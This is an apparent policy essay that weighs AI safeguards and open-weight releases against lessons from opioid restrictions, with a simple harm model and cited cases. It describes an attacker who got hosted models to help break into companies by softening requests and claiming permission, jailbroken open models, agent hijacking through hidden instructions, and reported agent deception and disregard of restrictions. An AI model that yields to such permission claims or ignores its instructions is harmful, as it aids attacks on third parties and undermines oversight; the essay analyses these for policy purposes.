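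NPR quotes researchers who say altered models can also help with security research and help police simulate terrorist attacks. One of these researchers, Samuel Hunter, worries less about the information the models give than about their tone. Some respond to a violent plan with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards carrying it out.

### Z.ai delays its own model

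Open-weight developers sometimes restrict access too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use it in the meantime, in controlled environments. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

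This was trusted access with an end date. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement, a contrast that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* draws. Z.ai published its weights after the two weeks, and Hugging Face's page for the model later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. (One person or company can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users.)

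Most of Z.ai's new protections stopped being effective once the model was released. People who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring. Despite its refusal training, the released version refused nothing in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

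The delay did give defenders a head start. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Two weeks may be enough to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer than that to install the fixes. The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders more time. AISI says those with access to the best hosted models can use it to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On AISI's figures, the lag has shrunk to between four and seven months.

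### What a provider can no longer see

Besides logging requests and banning users, a company that hosts a model can look for patterns of misuse, improve its safeguards when someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

Losing them can matter more than a small difference in ability. Suppose a provider bans an attacker after ten attempts, and 14% of attempts produce a working attack, as with Mythos in Anthropic's test. The attacker can expect 1.4 working attacks before the ban. With a downloaded model that succeeds 12% of the time, nobody can ban him, and he can expect 12 working attacks from 100 attempts. More attempts are also affordable. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The ban would achieve less if the attacker could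 easily open another account.

Providers do not always notice misuse, either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and often gave only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he toned down his request, repeated that he had permission to do the work, and got what he wanted. (Student defenders who made the same kind of claim had more of their requests refused, though by older models.)

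OALABS Research investigated the case using a copy of the hacker's files on a server he had broken into. Uren expects attackers to be able to do the same kind of routine hacking with open-weight models, and thinks trying to keep dangerous models from attackers is futile.

That conclusion is fair for simple attacks, but the provider's records are more useful than it implies. Even if the provider misses an attack while it is happening, investigators may later be able to use those records to link an account to the crime and find other victims. A model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no such records with anyone else.

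### What is known about misuse

Attackers are using open-weight models, but nobody knows how much. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models without permission. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. The attacks that used resellers depended on hosted models, so tighter control of stolen or resold accounts might have hindered them.

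The NCSC also found that attackers had gained speed, persistence and lower costs, but no new kinds of attack. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though future versions may be stealthier. This suggests that the main danger so far is more attacks on poorly protected organisations, and such attacks do not require the most capable model.

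The rise is also recent. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping developers find and fix far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports could be right if attackers were using AI mainly against old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws.

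Individual cases are harder to interpret. In August researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had attacked Taiwan's government with open-source AI agents. An agent is the software that directs a model's work, and an open-source agent can use a hosted model, so the attacker may not have used an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, which shows that they were interested but not that any attack succeeded. The article also quotes a security consultant who says that much of the AI-written attack code seen in real incidents is poor.

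Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack on a building, and a user of a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Investigators learned of these cases because people wrote about them in places that researchers monitor. Someone who used a downloaded model and told nobody would not be counted, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Most of the hackers whose exposed logs Cisco Talos studied used hosted models, so misuse does not require open weights.

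### Risks to honest users

A company that connects a model to its email or files risks agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in a message or document and the model follows them. According to Longterm Wiki, CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found security weaknesses that put developers and users at risk. GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests, where none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used an automated system to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American hosted ones.

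GLM-5.3 has a different weakness. Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A company that gives such a model access to its systems can't rely on written instructions to restrain it. Irregular advises companies to test how well a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom. But hosted models can be just as unreliable. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models. Reuters found at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to evade restrictions by agents using Chinese models, according to AsiaOne, but no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operator's control.

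Users who run their own model also have to secure the computer it runs on. If that computer is left open to the internet, strangers may be able to use the model or read what staff have sent it. Versions with refusals removed carry a further risk, because the user has to trust whoever altered and uploaded the files.

Accuracy varies greatly with the task and the model's size. When CAISI asked models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's science and mathematics scores were much closer to theirs. Smaller models, the ones most organisations can afford to run, may do far worse. The smallest DeepSeek model in ADL's study gave partly nonsensical answers.

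In return, an organisation that runs a model itself can keep all of its data in-house and adapt the model to its own work. No provider can change or withdraw the model, and Fable 5's customers learned in June how much that can matter.

### A hospital, a security team and an attacker

The main danger for a hospital that switches models is error. A model's willingness to write attack code matters little to a hospital that wants to summarise patient records, and keeping the records on its own computers is a benefit. But none of these evaluations tested clinical work, and a small model that fits the hospital's budget may be much less accurate than the hosted model it replaces. Switching is reasonable for narrow tasks that staff can check, such as drafting letters from notes. It is much riskier for questions about diagnosis or treatment, where a convincing mistake could hurt a patient. A hospital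 that lets the model read incoming email should also test it against hijacking.

A security team has more to gain from moving to GLM-5.3, which finds known flaws about as well as the best hosted models, writes exploits better than the fallback that Fable 5's users get, and seldom refuses. The team's logs also stay on its own network. The team should still run the model on isolated machines with as little access as possible, since it may ignore instructions. For most defensive work, moving to a model like this is probably no more dangerous than staying with a hosted one, if the team has the hardware and skill to run it. The team would lose most on the hardest exploits and on long attack simulations, where Mythos and its rivals are still clearly better.

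An attacker who moves to an open-weight model is usually more dangerous to other people than one whom a hosted model's safeguards would have stopped. He meets few refusals and can try as often as he likes, and no provider can ban him or keep a record of what he did. For routine hacking, he loses little capability by switching. An attacker who could already fool a hosted model, like the man who broke into 14 companies, gains less, mainly freedom from later investigation. Hosted models are still better at the most difficult cyberattacks, so restricting them holds some attackers back for at least a few months. The same may be true of biological weapons, where a delay would matter most, but the published tests are too limited to show how much help an open-weight model could already give.

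## Does the lesson from opioids apply to AI?

The lesson applies in part. Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on the same factors in both cases, but most of them differ in size. People who lose access to an AI model don't go into withdrawal, and the model they switch to is usually weaker, whereas heroin and fentanyl were deadlier than the pills they replaced. Both differences make a restriction more likely to work for AI than it was for OxyContin in 2010, but this advantage is shrinking as open-weight models catch up.

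### What a block gains and what it costs

Suppose a provider blocks one kind of request, and everyone who sends it is either a risky user or a legitimate one. Let *h* be the harm a risky user would be expected to do with the model if nobody stopped him. After a block, he switches to a substitute with probability *s*, and there he does *k* times as much harm as he would have done with the original. Otherwise he gives up. On average, the block averts:

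harm averted per risky user = *h* × (1 − *s* × *k*)

The block backfires when *s* × *k* is greater than 1. This extends the earlier condition for drug deaths to harm of any kind.

A legitimate user gets some value *v* from the model. If she gives up after a block, she loses all of it. If she switches, she gets a value *w* from the substitute but takes on an added risk *e*, such as more mistakes or a greater chance that an outsider hijacks the model:

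cost per legitimate user = *v* if she gives up, or *v* − *w* + *e* if she switches

Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units. A block affects 100 risky users, with *h* = 1,000, *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, so it averts 100 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.3) = 70,000. It also affects 10,000 legitimate users, with *v* = 10. Half of them give up and lose 50,000 between them. The other half switch to a substitute with *w* = 8 and *e* = 1, and lose 15,000. The total cost is 65,000, so the block does slightly more good than harm. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result:

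| Assumptions | Harm averted | Cost to legitimate users | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70,000 | 65,000 | +5,000 |
| More risky users switch (*s* = 0.8) | 60,000 | 65,000 | −5,000 |
| Better substitute (*k* = 0.8, *w* = 9.5) | 52,000 | 57,500 | −5,500 |
| Filter blocks only 2,000 legitimate users | 70,000 | 13,000 | +57,000 |
| Risky users do a tenth of the harm (*h* = 100) | 7,000 | 65,000 | −58,000 |
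| Risky users do ten times the harm (*h* = 10,000) | 700,000 | 65,000 | +635,000 |

A block prevents less misuse when risky users switch to another tool, but it also does less harm to legitimate users who find a useful substitute. A study that counted everyone who moved to an open-weight model after a refusal would therefore not show whether the refusals had done good or harm.

A better substitute lets blocked attackers do more damage, but it also helps blocked defenders. In the third row, the added damage is larger than the added benefit, partly because half of the legitimate users give up and gain nothing from the better substitute.

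The formula leaves out risky users who stay with the original model and get around the block. If a share *j* of them do so, the harm averted falls to *h* × (1 − *j* − *s* × *k*). In the original example, if a fifth of the risky users got around the block, it would avert 50,000 and the small gain would become a loss of 15,000. The omission matters because many of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied used persuasive prompts to get help from hosted models.

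### Marginal risk

The quantity *h* × (1 − *s* × *k*) is a simple version of marginal risk, the harm a product makes possible beyond what people could do with the alternatives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that an open model's risk must be measured against its substitutes. The same reasoning applies to a hosted model. If testers get a model to write a dangerous piece of code, they have learned something about *h*, but how much harm a block would prevent also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere.

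Anthropic has reported very different marginal risks in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, *k* is close to zero and blocking prevents nearly all of the harm. In cybersecurity, it found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so *k* was close to 1 for those tasks. The case for blocking is much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though both classifiers belong to the same product.

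Researchers can sometimes estimate *s* × *k* from outcomes without knowing either number. After the Australian state of Victoria required doctors to check a prescription database, emergency visits involving prescription opioids fell by 11.8 per 100,000 people, while visits involving other substances rose by 7.3, according to a study described in Pain News Network's *Hydromorphone Injections Can Quickly Relieve Intractable Pain*. If the whole rise came from people who had lost their opioids, and the visits were equally serious, *s* × *k* was about 0.6, and the restriction would have prevented about 40% of the harm it appeared to prevent. The rise was short-lived, so the long-run value of *s* × *k* may be lower. Soliman's finding that American crackdowns prevented two pill deaths for each additional heroin death gives a similar value, 0.5.

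Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Calculating one would require counting attacks before and after a safeguard changed and knowing which model was used in each, but providers have no record of how people use downloaded models.

### How opioids and AI compare

| | Opioids | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Why blocked users switch | Withdrawal, craving or pain | An unfinished task or an expected profit |
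| The substitute | Stronger, with an unknown dose | Usually weaker, but with fewer refusals and no monitoring |
| Who suffers most from misuse | The user | Other people |
| What legitimate users usually lose | Relief from pain | Time, or the quality of an answer |
| The worst single event | A few deaths | Possibly a pandemic |

*Redditors in Recovery* (2019), a study of drug users' posts on Reddit, calls heroin an "obvious replacement" for prescription opioids because it was similar, fairly cheap and easy to get. Open-weight models increasingly fit the same description. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in late 2025 open models accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

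AI users, however, lack the compulsion that makes someone in withdrawal accept a worse drug from a stranger. Most people can put up with a chatbot refusing a question. Ben Pouladian, an investor who publishes research on AI companies, writes that Fable 5's safeguards kept interrupting his work on an introduction to biotechnology. He complained publicly, but he finished the work and kept his subscription. He calls the problem "annoying enough to write about and not annoying enough to leave over". He also says that people have twice asked him for a team in drug or climate research that would say on the record that a refusal changed what it built, and that he doesn't have one.

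This should make *s* lower for AI than for opioids, though not for every kind of user. A criminal gang that lives off ransomware has a strong reason to keep looking for a tool that works, so the people most likely to switch may be the ones who do the most harm. With OxyContin, too, most of the deaths seem to have been among a high-risk minority of the people who had misused it.

Dependence also explains why early restrictions on opioids seem to have worked better than late ones. The advantage of restricting AI early is instead that the restriction can take effect before a comparable open-weight model exists. Once one exists, blocking the hosted model no longer keeps the ability away from people who can run the open-weight one.

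Heroin was so much deadlier than pills that restricting pills could increase deaths even if most people who gave them up never tried heroin. When the substitute is weaker than the original, a restriction cannot increase the harm from risky users. If the substitute is half as harmful (*k* = 0.5), the restriction averts half of that harm even if every risky user switches. Open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, which is the best reason to expect AI restrictions to do better than the new OxyContin tablet did.

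The lag can shrink quickly. On ExploitBench, the test of writing attack code, GLM-5.2 scored about 31% as high as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GLM-5.3 scored about 70% as high two months later. As a very rough illustration, suppose harm rises in proportion to the score and 60% of blocked attackers switch. The share of harm a block averts would then have fallen from 81% to 58%. The release of a better hosted model lowers *k* again, but only for the things the new model does better, so a block on hosted models mostly delays access to any particular ability.

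*k* depends on more than the model's ability, because no provider can ban an attacker who runs his own model. In the earlier invented comparison, that advantage makes *k* about 8.6, even though the open-weight model is slightly weaker. A refusal that drove the attacker to his own model early could increase the total harm if the provider had been watching him closely and would have banned him anyway. Providers rarely catch misuse that reliably, as the case of the man who broke into 14 companies showed, so the true figure is probably much lower, but it could exceed 1 even while open-weight models remain less capable.

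Attempts are also far cheaper with some open-weight models than with GLM-5.2. Commey cites an AISI estimate of $1.19 for a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus. These figures are based on advertised model prices and exclude the attacker's time and the cost of getting into a target. The largest models are still hard to run privately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so an attacker without that equipment would have to rent the model from a company that could monitor him.

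A restriction might also help create a stronger substitute, as the growth of the heroin market may have helped bring in fentanyl. Frustrated customers could give developers of less restricted models money and attention. Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that Z.ai raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July 2026 and that its share price had risen almost ninefold since January. But nobody has shown how much of that success comes from refusals by more restricted models, so there is little evidence for this mechanism, though it is plausible.

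AI misuse mostly endangers other people, while drug misuse mostly endangers the user. This difference affects the ethics of restricting access as well as the tally of harms and benefits. Opioid limits partly protect people from their own choices, so many people would object to a policy that left those same people worse off. AI safeguards mainly protect strangers, who never agreed to take the risk, and that gives a government or company a stronger reason to inconvenience users.

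It also changes *e*, the added risk for legitimate users who switch. A pain patient who buys counterfeit pills may die, but for many AI users, such as a competent security team, *e* is close to zero.

Questions about drugs are an exception, because the person the model refuses may be the person in danger. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) distinguishes explaining how to test a substance for fentanyl, which protects people, from explaining how to make methamphetamine. It argues that a model that refuses all such questions can increase harm, because users may take the drugs anyway, without guidance. Refusing these users is the closest AI equivalent to undertreatment in medicine.

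A block is harder to justify when it affects more legitimate users for each risky one. In the invented example, the block prevents 700 units of harm for each risky user and causes 6.5 for each legitimate user, so it is worthwhile only if there is at least one risky user for about every 108 legitimate ones. Malicious requests to a widely used AI model may be much rarer than that, so a broad block can do more harm than it prevents unless each malicious user could do enormous damage.

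On the other hand, each false positive usually does less harm. A forced taper left some patients suicidal, whereas Pouladian lost some time. But a few false positives may do very great harm, such as those that affect a company in the middle of a break-in or a laboratory whose drug research slows down. A count of blocks can't show this, because it treats a blocked homework question the same as a failed investigation.

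Opioids kill tens of thousands of people a year, one or a few at a time. This is a disaster, but it also gives researchers enough cases to see whether a policy is working. An engineered pandemic might happen once or never. Researchers couldn't compare states that had more pandemics with states that had fewer, and there might be no sign that a policy was failing until the first pandemic happened.

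A very small chance of a very large loss can dominate *h*. If a risky user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm worth a billion units, that adds 1,000 to *h*, as much as the whole of *h* in the invented example. If the chance is one in ten million, it adds only 100. Experts may be unable to tell these two probabilities apart, yet the table shows that such a difference can turn a worthwhile block into a very bad one, or the reverse.

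### Earlier uses of the comparison

No published work appears to have applied the evidence on opioid restrictions and substitution to AI safeguards in detail, though several writers have come close. Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, points out that fentanyl and handguns are available all over the world, yet shops don't sell them beside the groceries. He argues that society wants some friction between a harmful impulse and the act, and should want the same from AI models. He uses fentanyl to defend restriction but doesn't discuss what happened when the United States restricted opioid pills.

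The Washington Examiner's *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* compares weak oversight of AI to an earlier period in the opioid epidemic, when Purdue's assurances about OxyContin went largely unchallenged and families suffered. That lesson is compatible with the one about substitution. The epidemic began with too little restriction, and some of the later restrictions did harm because so many people already depended on the drug.

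In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the substitution argument for AI without drawing on the opioid comparison. He argues that if governments restrict access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, activity will move from places that someone can audit to places that nobody can. His best evidence is a chip-smuggling case. After the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips, smugglers used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Department of Justice broke up the network. But a single case doesn't show what share of demand the controls stopped, and export controls can slow a country down even if some chips get through.

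Gomes also cites a survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. An organisation can be in that group because of a single employee, so the figure shows that evasion is widespread among organisations but not that most employees use banned tools.

### The case against strict safeguards

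Critics argue that strict safeguards stop the wrong people, because attackers lie, use stolen accounts or download an open-weight model, while honest defenders accept the refusal or lose time on paperwork. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face concluded from his company's break-in that all defenders should have powerful models without restrictions, not just a few defenders selected by a provider.

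Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also cites the break-in in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. He thinks developers should put less effort into making models safe and more into making sure people use them responsibly, because whether a model helps or hurts, like a hammer, depends mostly on the person using it. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, including those for clearly criminal acts.

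The Hugging Face case is good evidence that *v* can be very large for a defender in an emergency. It provides little evidence about *s* or *k*, because the attacker wasn't a criminal choosing between models. Commey adds that nobody ran the same investigation with different models, so GLM-5.2's contribution to the outcome is unknown. Ng's hammer analogy also leaves out scale, since a hammer doesn't let one person attack thousands of companies.

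A second argument is that restrictions are unfair to people who have done nothing wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, points out that when a government restricts what AI companies may release, the wider public can lose useful tools because of a few criminals. The institute considers such measures harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as making society more resilient to attacks.

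Uren makes a practical version of this argument about cybersecurity. He expects that everyone will eventually be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, so he wants governments to focus on securing computer systems instead of restricting access. In the formula, this means *s* × *k* would approach 1 for hackers whatever providers do, and a block would still do harm but have hardly any benefit.

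Some officials have considered restricting the substitutes too. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration weighed action against open-source models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dozens of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The companies concede that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, cloud computing or software for running open models.

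Removing the substitute can make a restriction worse overall. In the invented example, if nobody could switch, the block would avert the full 100,000 in harm, but all 10,000 legitimate users would lose the full value of 10, for a total loss of 100,000. The net gain would fall from 5,000 to zero. Sherman (2026) makes this point about a possible American ban on Chinese models in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Under such a ban, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already refused to help. Sherman adds that people may not notice harms like this until an incident is under way.

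### The case for strict safeguards

The case for caution is strongest in biology. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had not signed the open letter. He agrees that open-weight models widen access and increase competition, but not that wide access to powerful abilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with common materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

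A footnote to the post, which Pouladian quotes, explains why AI might change a danger that has existed for decades. Amodei believes that people are protected by "a negative correlation between intellectual capability and desire to commit catastrophic harm". Few people have both the ability and the desire to make a biological weapon. A model that gave the ability to people who already had the desire would remove that protection.

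Pouladian concedes that Amodei is talking about people who want to make such a weapon but lack the skill, which answers his own first reaction that anyone who wanted to make one would have done it already. His better objection is that published research already contains much of the information, and the hard part is practical laboratory skill that nobody writes down. If he is right, *h* is much smaller than Anthropic fears. But Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give operational support on others, which suggests that it offers more than a summary of the literature. A controlled trial with novices in a laboratory would be better evidence than either argument.

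Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A safety classifier protects less against these governments than against a lone amateur, because a government can train its own scientists, steal a model or run an open-weight one. The argument for blocking is therefore strongest where users have few alternatives.

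Another benefit of restricting access is delay. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she suggests using it to help the operators of essential services prepare for AI-driven attacks and to put new defensive tools into common software. She doesn't think anyone can permanently keep these abilities from spreading.

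A delay helps only if defenders finish their preparations before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives an example in which, on average, defenders need two years to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find another model. Even with a year of exclusive access, the defenders finish first only about 11% of the time. A longer period of exclusive access hardly helps, because in most cases the attackers have found a substitute by then.

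Miessler argues that friction can reduce harm even when a determined person could get around it. Someone seriously planning an attack may download another model, but someone acting on a passing impulse may not. The opioid evidence gives some support to this argument, because the new OxyContin tablet did less harm in states where heroin was hard to find.

Evidence from cybercrime also supports it, and Uren describes some of it in the same newsletter in which he calls keeping models from criminals unwinnable. Since 2024, the international police campaign Operation Endgame has repeatedly shut down services that criminals use to spread malicious software. Several came back, one within three months and another within five. But the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods after each loss, and that some sellers became more suspicious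 of new customers. Uren compares the shutdowns to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. The same reasoning could apply to safeguards on AI models, although police can shut down a revived service again, whereas nobody can take down every copy of a published model.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey has published the most complete attempt to combine these arguments in one calculation. Commey asks whether a developer should publish a dangerous model's weights, which is slightly different from asking whether a hosted model should refuse a request, but the answers to both depend on who would find a substitute and how soon.

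The model separates three groups. Sophisticated attackers work hard to find a substitute, opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, and defenders are spread across many organisations. Under a restriction, the chance that group *i* has found an adequate substitute by time *t* is:

chance of access = 1 − exp(−*λᵢ* × *t*)

Here *λᵢ* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and the average wait is 1/*λᵢ*. In Commey's main example, the average wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, about 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would give access to the remaining 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders, so it would help the defenders more. But it would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise not have found a substitute.

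If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, the result reverses. In another of Commey's examples, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders after a year. The common claim that restrictions only hurt defenders is therefore true only under some conditions.

Commey then compared four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal safeguards. He calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Continued control was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

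Commey chose the assumptions behind these percentages to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the assumptions' ranges, control was best 32.3% of the time, and when he narrowed them, it was best 7.7% of the time. Still, each policy can be best under assumptions that a reasonable person might hold.

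### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in public, partly because they often have different dangers in mind. Critics usually talk about cybersecurity, where good substitutes exist and defenders need the same help as attackers. Advocates of strict safeguards emphasize biology most, where the potential harm is much larger and the substitutes may be much worse. Ng wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests, and Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models and describes those without dangerous abilities as "a public good".

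For routine hacking, the dispute is mainly about *s* × *k*, and the critics have the better evidence. Open-weight models can do most of this work, and hosted models often help attackers who lie. Strict blocks on simple tasks, such as finding known kinds of flaw, probably prevent little. For the hardest attacks, hosted models are still well ahead of open-weight ones, so a block can delay attackers by several months.

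In biology, the disagreement is about *h* and *k*. Anthropic believes that its best models could make a catastrophe noticeably more likely and that no substitute offers the same help. Sceptics such as Pouladian doubt the first claim. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, while Pouladian would rather let developers release a model and watch what happens. He admits that his approach is riskier, because nobody can withdraw a model after publication. Developers can lift an unnecessary block, as Anthropic partly did in August, although biologists can't recover the time they lost. While the evidence remains this thin, that difference favours caution.

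The open letter assumes that wide access will help defenders more than attackers, because many teams can find and repair flaws. Amodei doubts this. The balance may well differ by field. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, although many owners install it late. There is no equivalent for a new biological virus. Neither side has measured how much protection wider access would add.

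Both sides also lack figures for how much restrictions harm legitimate users. Pouladian notes that Amodei's post doesn't mention false positives. Commey lists six important quantities that nobody has measured, including the chance that a provider blocks legitimate defensive work and the time it takes to get an exemption. The critics' evidence is mostly individual stories.

Commercial interests make each side suspicious of the other. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models benefit from scrutiny of open ones, and quotes critics who call this regulatory capture, the use of safety rules by large companies to keep out competitors. OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open models two days later. These interests are a reason to ask both sides for measurements, but they don't make either side's argument wrong.

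Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Two people could agree that a safeguard delays thousands of useful medical projects by a few months and lowers the chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000, and still disagree about whether it is worth having. Most opioid policies involve a less stark choice, because researchers can measure both the benefits and the harms by counting the people who become ill or die.

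## How can dangerous capabilities be restricted at less cost to legitimate users?

Developers can give a partial answer instead of blocking a request entirely, exempt vetted users, or provide the results of a dangerous capability without giving access to the model. Vetting helps professionals most, but only those who can prove their identity and who apply before they need access. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these methods reduces switching to less restricted models.

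### Answers that stop short of a refusal

Falling back to a weaker model reduces undertreatment harm because the user gets some help instead of none. It can also reduce switching if the weaker model is about as good as one the user could download. Fable 5.1's fallback for cybersecurity, Opus 4.8, doesn't meet that condition because it scored below the downloadable GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's hacking tests. For biology, Anthropic uses the newer Opus 5 as the fallback.

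A developer could therefore choose a fallback that roughly matches the best open-weight model and upgrade it as those models improve. An attacker would gain little that he couldn't get elsewhere, and the developer could still monitor him. The attacker would save the cost of hardware, though, and in biology a developer might think even that level of help too dangerous. The fallback also has to answer the requests sent to it, which a model with its own safeguards may not do. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, for example, has safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

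Anthropic's apps tell users when a fallback has happened and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. A visible notice helps attackers, who learn that they have triggered a classifier and can try other wording. But a silent fallback would mislead honest users, such as a scientist comparing 100 answers who might not know that 15 came from a weaker model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback.

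Another option is for the model to give a partial answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. Older refusal training taught models to either comply with a request or decline it. With GPT-5, OpenAI began rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. For example, a model asked about a malicious program might explain what it does and how to remove it, but leave out code for building one.

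Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that partial answers would give users less reason to leave. But a partial answer may reveal too much, which ADL suspects is partly why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in its test. Partial answers also do little for a defender who needs the part the model withholds, such as a working exploit.

Users can report a mistaken block to Anthropic, which uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. This helps later users more than the person who made the report. An appeal would need a human reviewer who could release the blocked answer. If 10,000 people appealed each day and each case took five minutes, a developer would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Appeals are more practical for vetting decisions, which are fewer and affect all of a person's later requests.

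### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic divided its main programme for security professionals into three levels in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
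| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | High-risk test attacks on those systems | Up to 25 | None |

Every level includes the Mythos models. Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards stay in place too.

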